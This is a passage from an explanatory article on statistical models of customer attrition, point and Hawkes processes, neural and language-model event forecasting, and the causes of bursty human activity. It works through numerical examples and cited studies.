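1 ÷ {1 + μ ÷ (λ + μ) × [exp((λ + μ)s) − 1]}.

The table applies this to two invented customers. Both have a 2% weekly hazard of leaving, so they stay for 50 weeks on average. One buys once a week and the other about twice a year (λ = 0.04).

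| Weeks since last purchase | Weekly buyer still active | Twice-a-year buyer still active |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 4 | 47% | 92% |
| 8 | 1% | 83% |

After eight weeks the weekly buyer has missed about eight expected purchases, which would be very unlikely if she were still a customer. The other buyer was expected to make only about a third of a purchase in that time, so the silence is hardly evidence that this customer has left. In practice the shop doesn't know either customer's rate and has to estimate it from the customer's frequency and what it knows about its other customers.

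Many managers use a simpler rule and count a customer as gone after a fixed period without a purchase. An eight-week rule would correctly count the weekly buyer as gone but would probably be wrong about the other customer. Still, *Customer-Base Analysis and Latent Attrition Models*, an online textbook chapter, cites work by Wübben and Wangenheim (2008) in which such rules often forecast the behavior of the customer base as a whole as well as the probability models did.

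Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005), in *“Counting Your Customers” the Easy Way*, changed the assumption about leaving to make the model easier to compute. In their version, the BG/NBD, a customer can leave only immediately after a purchase, with probability q each time. The probability of silence for s weeks after a repeat purchase is then

q + (1 − q)exp(−λs),

which is the split-population formula, with q as the share who never act again. Every repeat purchase in effect sends out a new mailing.

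The change makes the model assume that frequent buyers leave sooner, because they have more occasions to leave. *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models* (Ghosh and Schein, 2026) describes this assumption as often untrue in practice. The model also counts a customer who never makes a repeat purchase as active forever, because that customer never gets an occasion to leave.

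Fader and colleagues compared the two models on data from 2,357 customers who made their first purchase at CDNOW, an online music shop, in early 1997. They estimated each model on the first 39 weeks and forecast the next 39. Both models slightly underestimated total purchases, the Pareto/NBD by 2% and the BG/NBD by 4%.

Of the 2,357 customers, 1,411 (60%) made no repeat purchase in the first 39 weeks. In the next 39 weeks they made 334 purchases, 18% of the total and an average of 0.24 each. The BG/NBD model forecast an average of 0.23, and the Pareto/NBD model forecast 0.14. Fader and colleagues give this gap little weight because the two models' forecasts did not differ significantly across all customers.

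The models differ much more on whether these 1,411 people were still customers. The BG/NBD counts them all as active. The Pareto/NBD, with the estimates Fader and colleagues report, gives each of them less than a 50% chance of being active. Nobody can check which is right, because the shop never observes a customer leaving. It can check only the purchase forecasts, which are similar even though the models make very different assumptions about who has left.

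### Neural networks on the same task

Neural networks can learn patterns from purchase records without assuming steady rates. *Customer base analysis with recurrent neural networks* (2022) uses a network that processes each customer's history in order. In eight business settings, the network's forecasts were better than those of established models, both for individual customers and for whole groups.

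In *CLVAE*, Näf, Mbelson and Meierer (2026) tested the same kind of network on three retailers, where between 28% and 55% of customers had bought only once. They estimated each model on two years of purchases and then forecast each customer's spending over the following years. The network's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 22% lower than the Pareto/NBD's at one retailer after four years and 6% lower at another, but 15% higher at the third after three years.

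Their own model did best at every retailer and over every period. It keeps the Pareto/NBD's account of buying and leaving but uses a neural network to learn how the rates differ between customers. Its error was 23%, 14% and 3% lower than the Pareto/NBD's in the same three comparisons. This suggests that the old assumptions about individual behaviour are still useful when records are short, and that it is better to relax the assumptions about how customers differ. Ghosh and Schein also keep the assumption that customers buy and then leave, but use a neural network mainly for speed. They fitted their model to 5 million customers in 8 minutes, with no appreciable change in accuracy, and estimate that the best existing method would take three to four days.

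Näf and colleagues' main results give no separate score for customers who bought nothing. Squared errors also give most weight to big spenders, so a model could score well yet predict inactivity poorly. *Neural Network Based Parameter Estimation Method for the Pareto/NBD Model* (2019) examines customers who bought nothing, again using CDNOW data. The Pareto/NBD predicted that more people would buy nothing in the test period than actually did, and the neural networks' predictions were similar.

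Xie (2020), in *Comparative Models in Customer Base Analysis*, tested separately how well models predict whether each customer will be inactive in a coming period and how many purchases each will make. Xie compared a version of the Pareto/NBD with machine-learning methods on data from an online grocer, a mobile game and CDNOW, using 91 combinations of observation period and forecast period for each dataset. On CDNOW, the Pareto/NBD was never the most accurate model of inactivity, and its accuracy was on average 13 percentage points below that of the best machine-learning method. It was the best at predicting the number of purchases in 87 of the 91 combinations, though its average advantage was only about 0.01 purchases per customer.

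The grocer's results were similar, but for the game, the Pareto/NBD predicted inactivity nearly as accurately as the best alternative, and it predicted the number of purchases best in only 35 combinations. Xie found that the Pareto/NBD predicted inactivity better when customers were more active, and when the observation period was short and the forecast period long.

A customer can be active without buying in a given window. The twice-a-year buyer in the example above is certainly active just after a purchase, but has only a 14% chance of buying again within four weeks. A method trained directly to predict whether customers buy in the next four weeks doesn't need to estimate whether they have left. It doesn't have to be a neural network either. On CDNOW, logistic regression's average accuracy on inactivity was within 0.1 percentage points of the neural network's. Xie's comparison does not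 include a forecaster that predicts inactivity for every customer, which would often be right about people who rarely buy.

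## Repeated actions and the information in the gaps

In the mailing, each recipient leaves the risk set after one reply. But people can repeat many actions. Customers come back, and someone who has just sent a message can send another a minute later. Statisticians model records of repeated actions as *point processes*, which treat each act as a point on a timeline.

Suppose an organisation logs Ann's messages between 9:00 and 19:00. She sends three, at 11:00, 11:15 and 11:30, and nothing for the rest of the day. The log records only the three messages, but the seven and a half hours of silence are also evidence about how often she writes.

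### The rate of acting now, given the record so far

The *conditional intensity*, λ(t), is the expected rate of events at time t, given everything that happened before t. The chance of an event in a very short time dt after t is λ(t)dt. Rasmussen (2018), in *Lecture Notes*, defines it as the hazard of the next event, given the times of all earlier events. Each of Ann's messages ends one wait and starts another, so her intensity over the day is the hazard of each wait in turn.

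In a *Poisson process*, the intensity does not depend on the history. If Ann sends messages at a constant rate of 0.3 an hour, the chance that she sends nothing in the next hour is exp(−0.3), or 74%, whether her last message was a minute ago or yesterday. The Pareto/NBD model assumes that customers buy this way while they are active.

The rate of a Poisson process can also vary with the time of day. Ann's rate could be 0.6 messages an hour until 13:00 and 0.1 an hour afterwards, which still averages three messages a day. A silent hour has a probability of 55% in the morning and 90% in the afternoon, so silence in the morning is stronger evidence that something has changed. Ann's earlier messages still make no difference to the forecast.

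### The price of silence

Fitting or comparing such models requires the likelihood of the whole record. Ann's day has four parts. The first is the wait until she wrote at 11:00 (t₁), which contributes λ(t₁) times the probability of silence up to t₁, just as a reply did in the mailing. The waits that ended at 11:15 and 11:30 contribute in the same way. The last part, the silence from 11:30 to 19:00, is a censored wait and contributes only the probability of silence.

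Each probability of silence is exp(−the integral of λ over that stretch). When the analyst multiplies the four parts together, the exponents add up to a single integral over the whole window, from 0 to T:

L = λ(t₁) × λ(t₂) × λ(t₃) × exp(−∫λ(t)dt).

Taking logarithms gives the formula for any number of events:

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫λ(t)dt.

The sum rewards a high rate at the moments when events happened, and the integral penalises predicting events at times when none came. For a Poisson process, the integral equals the number of events the model predicts for the window. The mailing's likelihood, h³⁰⁰ × exp(−5,558h), has the same form.

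The table shows the scores of two constant-rate models on Ann's day. Model A has a rate of 0.3 messages an hour and model B has a rate of 1.

| | Model A (0.3 an hour) | Model B (1 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log intensities at the three messages | 3 × ln 0.3 = −3.61 | 3 × ln 1 = 0 |
| Integral over ten hours | 3 | 10 |
| Log-likelihood | −6.61 | −10 |

Scoring only the event times would wrongly favor model B, since 0 is higher than −3.61. Model B predicts ten messages, and a Poisson process with that average produces three or fewer only about 1% of the time. Without the integral, a higher rate would always score better, so there would be no best rate. When the integral is included, the record is about 30 times as probable under model A as under model B, and 0.3 an hour is the best constant rate.

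Some work on neural networks leaves out part of the integral. *Flexible Intensities Matter* (Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle, 2026) points out that EasyTPP, a widely used benchmark, takes the first event as given and leaves out the silence after the last one. For Ann, this leaves two messages and the half hour between 11:00 and 11:30. Model A then scores −2.56 and model B scores −0.5, so the wrong model again scores higher. The best constant rate under this rule is four messages an hour, 13 times the rate for the full day. Mehrtens and colleagues train their own models on the full likelihood but report test scores by the benchmark's rule, so that others can compare the scores.

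The training objective in *From Hawkes Processes to Attention* (2026) also leaves out the time after the last event. On Ann's record, the best constant rate would then be 1.2 an hour. Leaving out one ordinary gap makes little difference in a record of 100 events, but leaving out the final gap matters much more when someone has stopped acting, because most of the evidence is then in that gap.

Even the full formula can give a misleading score if the log rounds its times. Suppose the log records only quarter hours, and a model puts its whole rate into one second at each quarter hour. The integral is still 3, but the intensity at each recorded message is now 270 an hour, and the log-likelihood rises from −6.61 to 13.8. The score improves because of the rounding, even though the model predicts Ann's messages no better. In *Neural Temporal Point Processes*, Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021)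 warn that a flexible model can improve its score without limit in this way. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two remedies. An analyst can spread the events at random within each recorded minute, or score the probability of the recorded interval instead of the density at an instant.

When a record contains several types of event, each type has its own intensity, or rate. Suppose Ann's rate is 0.2 an hour for e-mails and 0.1 for phone calls. The total rate is 0.3, and the next event is an e-mail with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or two thirds. The integral covers both types, so ten hours without a call lower the model's log-likelihood by 0.1 × 10 = 1, even if Ann sends e-mails throughout.

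### Events that set off more events

Ann's three messages came within half an hour, which a constant rate makes unlikely. One explanation is that each message makes another more likely for a while. Alan Hawkes proposed a model of this kind in 1971. The most common version of the *Hawkes process* has the intensity

λ(t) = μ + Σ α × exp(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum covers all events before t. The background rate μ is always present. Each event raises the intensity by α at once, and the increase then fades at rate β.

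Let μ = 0.12, α = 0.6 and β = 1 for Ann, with time in hours. The *branching ratio* is the average number of further messages that each message sets off directly. It equals α ÷ β, the area under one message's contribution to the rate, which is 0.6 here. Those messages set off others, so each message leads to 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …, or 1.5 further messages on average.

Laub, Taimre and Pollett show in *Hawkes Processes* (2015) that the branching ratio is also the share of events triggered by earlier ones, so 60% of Ann's messages would be follow-ups. Her long-run rate is μ ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.3 an hour, the same as in model A. At a branching ratio of 1 or more, a single event would lead to infinitely many others on average.

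Just after the 11:30 message, the three contributions bring Ann's intensity to 1.55 an hour. If she then stays silent for s hours, it falls to

0.12 + (1.55 − 0.12) × exp(−s).

| Hours of silence after 11:30 | Intensity (messages an hour) | Chance of a message in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 13% |

Model A gives 26% in every row. Under the Hawkes process, silence is less likely at first than later, and the next message would raise the intensity again. Both models give the silence from 11:30 to 19:00 a probability of about 10%.

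The Hawkes process gives Ann's day a log-likelihood of −5.70, against −6.61 for model A. The Poisson process with a busy morning does better than both, at −4.53. All three intensities have an integral of 3, so the scores differ only because of the intensities at the three moments when she wrote. A busy morning and messages that prompt more messages would both produce bursts, and one day is far too little data to tell them apart.

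Forecasting further ahead with a Hawkes process usually takes simulation, because each future message would change the rate. Mehrtens and colleagues describe an exact method. The analyst draws a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then finds when the accumulated intensity reaches that number. Starting from 11:30, a draw of 1 puts Ann's next message at about 12:28, and a draw of 2 puts it at about 16:20. The analyst adds that message to the history, draws again, and continues to the end of the window. Thousands of runs give a forecast of how many messages Ann will send and when.

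The effect of an event can fade by a power law instead of exponentially. Seismologists use a power law for aftershocks, and *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that aftershocks of large earthquakes can continue for ten years or more. If each of Ann's messages added 0.6 ÷ (1 + s)² to the hourly rate after s hours, the branching ratio would still be 0.6, but a message's effect after ten hours would be about 180 times larger than under exponential decay.

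Events can also make further events less likely. Laub, Taimre and Pollett give the example of a driver who is more careful for a while after a speeding ticket. The basic Hawkes formula adds up the contributions of past events and cannot represent this, since subtracting contributions could make the rate negative. Researchers therefore pass the sum through a function that keeps it above zero. They can also use the *self-correcting process* of Isham and Westcott (1979), in which the rate rises during silence and drops after each event. This might suit visits to a petrol station, which become more likely as the time since the last visit grows.

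Under a Hawkes process with a positive background rate, another event always comes eventually. Rasmussen shows that a point process can also stop for good. If the intensity falls fast enough that its integral over all future time, Λ, is finite, the chance that no event ever comes is exp(−Λ). In the mailing's split-population model, 69% never reply, so Λ is −ln 0.69, or 0.37.

### Letting a neural network replace the formula

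The standard Hawkes process assumes that past events act separately and that their effects add up. People may not behave so simply. A message that gets a quick answer may end an exchange, while one that gets no answer may lead to a reminder. *Neural point processes* replace the fixed formula with a network that learns from many records how the history affects the next event. Shchur and colleagues divide the calculation into three steps:

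1. Turn each past event into a list of numbers, usually based on the gap since the previous event and the type of event.
2. Condense all the past events into one list of fixed length, the *history vector*.
3. Use the history vector to calculate a distribution for the time and type of the next event.

In the second step, a *recurrent network* goes through the events in order. After each one, it calculates a new history vector from the old vector and the latest event. At 11:30, for example, it would combine its summary of Ann's earlier messages with the new message and the 15-minute gap before it. Computation grows in proportion to the number of events.

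A *transformer*, the kind of network used in most language models, looks back at all the past events for each prediction. It gives each event a weight and adds up the weighted contributions, an operation called attention. This resembles the sum in the Hawkes formula, except that the network learns how much each event matters. *From Hawkes Processes to Attention* uses the resemblance to build a transformer as a generalised Hawkes process. Because the network compares each event with all earlier ones, a record twice as long takes about four times the computation.

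For the third step, many models calculate an intensity from the history vector. A typical formula, which Liu and Quan (2024), in *TPP-LLM*, use for each type of event, is

λ(t) = log(1 + exp(a(t − tₙ) + w·h + b)).

Here tₙ is the time of the last event, h is the history vector, and the network learns a, w and b. The outer function, softplus, keeps the rate positive. The history vector doesn't change until the next event, so during a gap the rate changes only through the term a(t − tₙ). The rate falls throughout the gap if a is negative and rises throughout if a is positive, so it cannot fall in the evening and rise again the next morning within the same gap.

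Suppose there is one type of event, a is −0.8 and w·h + b is 1. The rate is then 1.31 an hour right after an event, 0.80 after one silent hour and 0.11 after four. Its integral over all future time is only about 2.26, so the model gives a 10% chance that the person never acts again. A formula like this can therefore imply that some people stop for good, even if its designers didn't intend that.

More flexible versions let the intensity change direction within a gap. In the *neural Hawkes process* of Mei and Eisner (2017), the history vector keeps changing between events. In the model of Mehrtens and colleagues, a transformer outputs the intensity at a series of points, and straight lines connect them, so the intensity can rise and fall several times.

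The shape chosen for the intensity curve also affects how a program calculates the penalty for a gap with no events, which is the integral of the intensity over the gap. For most neural intensities, the integral has no simple formula, so the program estimates it by averaging the intensity at a sample of times and multiplying by the length of the gap. The sample can miss a narrow peak, which lets the model predict events there with almost no penalty. If the curve is made of straight-line segments, the program can calculate the integral exactly.

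Other models skip the intensity and predict the distribution of the next gap directly. The network might give Ann's next gap a 70% chance of being a short one, typically 15 minutes, and a 30% chance of being a long one, typically 22 hours. Suppose that only 0.3% of short gaps, but almost all long ones, last more than four hours. If she has been silent for four hours, the chance that this is a long gap is then

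0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.003) ≈ 0.99.

The implied intensity is high at first, close to zero in the evening and high again the next morning. For these models, the log-likelihood is the sum of the log densities of the observed gaps, plus the log of the probability that the last gap extends past the end of the window. Rasmussen shows that this equals the log-likelihood from the intensity formula. The program can get the probability of silence directly from the gap distribution, so it doesn't need to estimate an integral. But the gap distribution usually covers only finite gaps, which rules out the possibility that events stop for good.

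### Language models trained on event records

Most neural point processes treat the type of an event only as a label. In one set of Amazon reviews, for example, type 0 stands for women's shoes, but the number 0 doesn't show that shoes are related to other clothing. A language model can use the words "women's shoes" themselves. Researchers usually *fine-tune* an existing language model, which means training it further on a narrower task.

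Liu and Quan keep the point process and use the language model for the second of the three steps. They give the model a short description of the task, followed by each event as words plus a list of numbers that encodes the time. The model's internal state at the end of each event serves as the history vector, and the softplus formula above turns it into an intensity. They fine-tune the model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training objective combines the likelihood with the errors in the predicted type and time. The integral in the likelihood runs only from the first event to the last.

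Chen and Gan argue that simply placing the time next to the words gives the time too little influence on how the model interprets the words. Their system adds two components before the language model. One combines the time and the words within each event. The other adjusts the attention between events according to how far apart in time they are.

A more radical approach turns the times into *tokens* as well. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. In *Byte-token Enhanced Language Models for Temporal Point Processes Analysis*, Kong, Tong and colleagues (2025) store each gap as a 32-bit (four-byte) number. They add 256 new tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen2.5, an open language model, one for each possible value of a byte. A gap of 0.075999237 then takes four tokens instead of the 11 needed with Qwen2.5's ordinary vocabulary. The model first learns to predict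 every next token in complete event records. It then learns to produce the next event's time, type or description from part of a record.

This training needs no integral because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so giving more probability to a short gap leaves less for long ones. That accounts for the silence between events, but neither stage includes a term for the silence after the last event. Kong and colleagues include one in their theory.

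The chance of a long silence is also hard to calculate from these byte tokens. In Kong and colleagues' example, the first byte holds the number's finest detail and the last byte mostly determines its size. To calculate the exact chance that Ann stays silent for more than four hours, a program would have to sum probabilities over about 16.8 million combinations of the first three bytes. It is easier to estimate the chance by having the model generate many gaps and counting how many exceed four hours.

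*Temporal Tokenization Strategies for Event Sequence Modeling with Large Language Models* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with four others. The simplest writes the gap as ordinary digits. Another uses calendar tokens, such as one for the month and one for the day, which can help if people act at regular times.

A third method divides the range of gaps into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token. The bins can have equal widths, or they can be spaced logarithmically, so that bins for short gaps are narrower and more precise. Because each gap is a single token, the chance of a silence longer than four hours is roughly the sum of the probabilities of the bins above four hours.

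The last method fits the bins to the data and can use several tokens to record a gap. The first token gives the nearest of 64 typical values, the second gives the nearest of 64 values for the remaining error, and so on. Four tokens can represent 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) combinations.

### Models that need no retraining

The methods above are all trained on records of the kind they will forecast. Berghaus, Seifner and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Temporal Point Processes with Foundation Inference Models*, train one network entirely on simulated records and then apply it to real ones. They generated 14.4 million events from 72,000 point processes. Some processes had constant background rates, and others had rates that rose and fell regularly or were high only at the start. Each type of event could raise, lower or have no effect on the chance of another type.

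In training, the network gets a set of records from one process and the history of another record from the same process, and it estimates the intensity given that history. The training objective is the likelihood, including its integral. Because the process changes from one training example to the next, the network learns to infer a process's rules from sample records. A user with real data supplies up to 2,000 records as examples and one person's history, without changing the network's weights.

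For each type of event, the network produces three numbers: the intensity right after the last event, the level it approaches during silence, and the speed of the change. For Ann after 11:30, the Hawkes process above corresponds to 1.55, 0.12 and 1. The network recalculates all three after every event, so it can represent more than ordinary Hawkes processes. But because the level approached during silence is always above zero, the model can predict a very long silence but not a permanent one.

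The invented records also limit what the network can recognise. In New York taxi data, pick-ups and drop-offs alternate almost perfectly, and Berghaus and colleagues note that their invented processes do not explicitly include this pattern. A user can fine-tune the network on real records to teach it patterns that the invented ones lack. *On Foundation Models for Temporal Point Processes to Accelerate Scientific Discovery* (2025) suggests using the resulting intensities to simulate future events or to study how one type of event affects another.

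The programs in *EVIL* also work from a few example records and one partial history, without retraining for each dataset. A language model improves the forecasting program but does not make the forecasts, so people can read the program's rules. The task is to predict the times and types of the next N events, so a program cannot predict that fewer than N will occur.

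## Why human activity comes in bursts

Ann's three messages in half an hour, followed by nothing until evening, are an example of a *burst*, a short run of activity with long silences around it. Records of phone calls, library loans, print jobs and web visits show the same pattern. Researchers have argued about its cause since 2005. The cause affects whether a forecaster should look at a person's other tasks, the clock, or the last few minutes of the record.

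### Measuring bursts

The usual measure, the *burstiness parameter*, compares the spread of the gaps between events with their average:

B = (standard deviation − mean) ÷ (standard deviation + mean).

Three invented records illustrate B, each with gaps that average 60 minutes. In the regular record, every gap lasts exactly 60 minutes, so the standard deviation is 0 and B is −1. In the random record, a Poisson process, the standard deviation equals the mean, so B is 0. The bursty record has eight gaps of 5 minutes and two of 280. Its standard deviation is 110 minutes, so B is (110 − 60) ÷ (110 + 60), or about 0.29.

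B gets close to 1 when the standard deviation is many times the mean, which is impossible in a short record. With ten gaps, the standard deviation is at most three times the mean, so B cannot exceed 0.5. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) proposes a correction. The corrected formula in Karsai and Jo's *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) raises the bursty record's score to about 0.55.

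B also doesn't depend on the order of the gaps. The *memory coefficient*, M, is the correlation between each gap and the next. For the bursty record, B is 0.29 in any order, but M is 0.36 if the two long gaps come one after the other in the middle and −0.19 if four short gaps come before each long one.

*Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008) uses a different formula for burstiness but the same idea of memory. It reports strong bursts and almost no memory in e-mails, calls, library loans and printing, whereas earthquakes and daily rainfall had both bursts and memory. Karsai and Jo report a similar result for one of the most active editors of the English Wikipedia, whose 1.1 million edits have a burstiness (B) of 0.914 and a memory (M) of 0.017.

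Gaps can depend on one another even when M is near zero. Karsai and Jo also count the edits in each run, where a run ends when the editor pauses for longer than a cut-off. If the gaps were independent, the chance of a run would fall exponentially with its length. The editor's long runs are much more common than that for cut-offs from five minutes to three hours. *Limits of memory coefficient in measuring correlated bursts* (2018) questions how well M detects such runs.

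### Tasks waiting in a queue

Barabási, in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005), explained bursts by the way people choose what to do next. The argument has four steps:

1. A person keeps a list of things to do, each with a priority.
2. She almost always does the most important one next, and a new task takes its place on the list.
3. Important tasks therefore wait hardly any time, while unimportant ones wait until nothing better is left.
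4. These uneven waits produce uneven gaps between her e-mails.

In simulations, the first two steps produce waits that follow a power law with an exponent of 1, even with only two tasks on the list, so there are as many waits between 1 and 10 minutes as between 10 and 100. If the person chose tasks at random, long waits would be exponentially rare. In the e-mail records of one university user, both the gaps between messages and the reply times had an exponent of about 1.

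*Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* extended the explanation to web browsing, library visits and stock trading. *Human Dynamics* applied a version of it to the letters of Darwin and Einstein. In this version, letters arrive at one rate and the writer answers them at another. In a 1920 reply, Einstein mentions finding a letter from the previous September in "a mountain of correspondence". Both men's reply times had an exponent of 3/2, and the paper concluded that letters and e-mail belong to different classes of behaviour.

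In their *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral reanalyzed the same e-mail data, from 3,188 accounts over 83 days. They found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve, fits better than a power law. Even when they started by giving the power law a 90% probability of being right, its probability fell to nearly zero once they took the data into account. The difference matters because a log-normal has a typical gap, about 45 minutes for one user, and a power law has none.

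Barabási, Goh and Vázquez argued in their *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails"* that the power law and the log-normal have the same leading term and that 83 days of data were too few to tell them apart. They also asked what process would produce a log-normal, and fairly pointed out that the test used a power law with sharp limits, whereas the exact solution of the queue model fades out gradually.

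The model's own behaviour is harder to defend. Stouffer and colleagues found that, with the settings that matched the data, the model does 99.9% of tasks as soon as they arrive, and its list fills up with trivial ones. *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* adds that someone sending 100 e-mails a day would need about 300 years to reach the model's steady state.

Barabási and colleagues replied that people do answer many e-mails immediately, if response time is measured from when the recipient next sends any message. But the recipient may have read the e-mail earlier or later than that.

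The fourth step is the weakest. The model does one task in each time step, so the gaps between its actions are all the same length. Barabási suggests that e-mail competes with a person's other activities, which could make the gaps uneven, but the basic model does not distinguish e-mail from other activities. Goh and Barabási note that queue models describe how long tasks wait, not the gaps between actions.

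### Days, weeks and sittings

*A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2008) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on people prioritizing tasks. A person is more likely to start e-mailing at some hours and on some days of the week, and after sending one message she tends to send several more in quick succession. Within these patterns the timing is random. The long gaps between messages come mostly from nights and weekends, and the short ones from messages sent in the same sitting.

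If this explanation is right, someone who writes during the same eight hours each day will have more gaps of between 16 and 32 hours than a smooth power law predicts. Malmgren and colleagues found this excess. They then tested both models on the 394 accounts with enough data. At the 5% level, they rejected the power law (with an exponential cut-off) for 344 accounts and their own model for one.

An exactly correct model should fail such a test for about 20 of 394 users. This model estimates each person's daily and weekly pattern and sitting lengths from that person's record, and its failure for only one user suggests that it is flexible enough to fit almost anyone. It still describes people's activity much better than the power law does.

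*On universality in human correspondence activity* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2009) fits a similar model to letters written by 16 people, including Darwin, Einstein, Freud and Hemingway. The letters carry only dates, so the model has no daily cycle, but it lets the rate of writing change from year to year. Einstein's rate rose about 50-fold over his life. The test rejected the model in 2 of Einstein's 54 periods, about as many as expected by chance, and the results for the other 15 people were also consistent with chance. Since one kind of model fits both letters and e-mail, a difference in their exponents is poor evidence that they come from two kinds of behaviour.

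Removing the daily and weekly cycles from a record shows how much of the burstiness they explain. *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (Jo, Karsai and colleagues, 2011) did this for 322 million calls by 5.2 million people over 119 days. It stretched time when people call a lot and compressed it when they call little, so that an hour in the middle of the night counts as a few minutes. B fell from 0.20 to 0.17 for a user with 200 calls, and from 0.47 to 0.25 for a user with 3,197 calls.

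Jo and colleagues conclude that the cycles are only part of the cause and that the way people carry out tasks may be another. But sittings would also remain after the cycles are removed. They could also explain the long runs of calls that *Universal features of correlated bursty behaviour* (2011) still finds after removing daily cycles. *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence* (Anteneodo, Malmgren and Chialvo, 2009) shows that the model with cycles and sittings also reproduces the correlations in e-mail records.

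Queues may still help explain how long people take to reply. *New activity pattern in human interactive dynamics* (2014) measures reply times by the writer's own activity instead of by the clock, so that nights and holidays don't count. It reports reply-time exponents near 3/2 for letters, e-mails and text messages. Cycles and sittings could therefore determine when someone writes, while priorities affect which message she answers.

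The shape of the curve can't show which explanation is right. In *Static heterogeneity generates apparent universality in first-passage bursty dynamics*, Møller, Rahe and colleagues (2026) recorded single molecules drifting under the tip of a microscope. The gaps between detections followed the same kind of curve as the gaps between e-mails, over a similarly wide range, with an average exponent of 0.94. In their simulations, the cause was that molecules move at different rates in different places near the tip, so this kind of curve can arise without priorities or weekly cycles. Karsai and Jo's review describes queues, memory and outside cycles as three families of explanation, does not choose between them, and calls the phenomenon "not fully understood".

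### Arriving in the middle of a silence

The average gap is a poor guide for forecasters, whatever causes the bursts. In the bursty record above, the average is 60 minutes, but no gap is close to that length.

Suppose someone checks the record at a random moment and waits for the next event. The two long gaps are only a fifth of the gaps, but they take up 560 of the 600 minutes, so the observer lands in one of them 93% of the time. The average wait is

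(mean ÷ 2) × [1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²],

which for the bursty record is 30 × (1 + 3.36), or 131 minutes. That is more than twice the average gap, even though the observer arrives partway through.

| Average wait for the next event (minutes) | Regular | Random | Bursty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From just after an event | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| From a random moment | 30 | 60 | 131 |
| After 10 minutes of silence | 50 | 60 | 270 |

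For the Wikipedia editor, a B of 0.914 means the standard deviation of the gaps between edits is about 22 times their mean. Someone who started watching at a random moment would wait an average of about 250 times the mean gap for the next edit.

After ten minutes of silence in the bursty record, the gap must be a long one, so the expected wait goes up, as it does with the mailing's falling hazard.

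If cycles cause much of the pattern, forecasters can do better by using the time of day as well as the average rate. Suppose Ann writes at random moments between 9:00 and 19:00, at an average of 0.3 messages an hour, and never outside those hours. The chance that she writes between 7:00 and 19:00 is 95%, and the chance that she writes in the following 12 hours is zero. A forecaster who knows only that she averages three messages a day would say 78% for both periods. Nothing else in her record, including what she wrote, would improve the correct forecasts, because her timing is otherwise random.

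### How well reply times can be predicted

Real reply times are just as lopsided. Kooti and colleagues studied about 2 million regular correspondents, who exchanged 187 million e-mails. The median reply time was 47 minutes, but the mean was 1,157 minutes, or more than 19 hours, and the standard deviation was almost two weeks. A forecaster who predicted the mean would overestimate the great majority of reply times.

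Some of the variation in reply times is systematic. The median was 13 minutes for teenagers and 47 for people over 50. It was 28 minutes for replies sent from phones and 62 for those sent from desktop computers. People also answered more slowly if a message arrived at night or at the weekend. The last reply in a thread was much slower than those before it, so a long delay is a sign that a conversation is ending.

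Kooti and colleagues then tried to predict the delay. They divided replies into three groups of about equal size: within 15 minutes, 15 to 164 minutes, and slower. For each pair, they trained on the first 75% of replies and tested on the rest. Always choosing the largest group was right 33.4% of the time, and repeating the person's last reply time was right 50.2% of the time. Their best method was right 58.8% of the time according to the summary table, or 55.8% according to the text. The gain over repeating the last reply time is about 9 or 6 percentage points, depending on which figure is correct.

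The method had 83 predictors, including the hour and the day of the week. Seven of them, all describing how quickly the two people had answered each other before, reached 58.3% on their own. So for this question, the hour and day added very little to what past reply times already predicted, unlike in the example of Ann. One reason may be that regular correspondents reply so quickly that most waits end before night. The predictors did not include the messages' wording, so the study can't show whether the hour matters more than the content.

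These figures cover only messages that people answered. A forecaster estimating how long Ben will take to reply also has to allow for the chance that he never will. The closest Kooti and colleagues came to predicting this was predicting whether a reply would be the last in its thread. They were right 65.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for always guessing the more common answer.

### Estimated limits on prediction

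An accuracy of 58.8% could be poor or close to the best possible. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to estimate the upper limit on accuracy. More work may improve a method that is far below the limit, but is probably wasted on one that is close to it.

Weak memory in human activity does not imply that the activity is unpredictable, although Goh and Barabási thought it suggested this. M measures only whether one gap helps to predict the next, and a forecaster can also use the time that has passed since the last event. If the gaps in the bursty record came in random order, M would be about zero, yet ten minutes of silence would still raise the expected wait from 60 minutes to 270.

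A more common approach starts from *entropy*, the average uncertainty about the next entry in a record, given all the earlier ones. *MPPN* (2023), a paper on forecasting long series, describes the procedure. The analyst first turns the record into a sequence with a limited number of possible values, N, and estimates its entropy, S, in bits. The highest possible accuracy, Π, is then the solution of an equation based on Fano's inequality:

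S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

*MPPN* points out that some method can reach this limit. But the analyst has to estimate the entropy from a limited record, and the estimate assumes that the person's habits stay the same. Malmgren and colleagues had to divide Einstein's letters into short periods because his habits changed. The limit also applies only to forecasts made from that record, so someone who knows that Ann is on holiday next week can do better.

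The result also depends on how the analyst divides up time. *Real Entropy Can Also Predict Daily Voice Traffic for Wireless Network Users* (2020) estimates the limit for phone users' voice traffic in intervals of two, five and ten minutes, and the limit rises as the intervals get longer.

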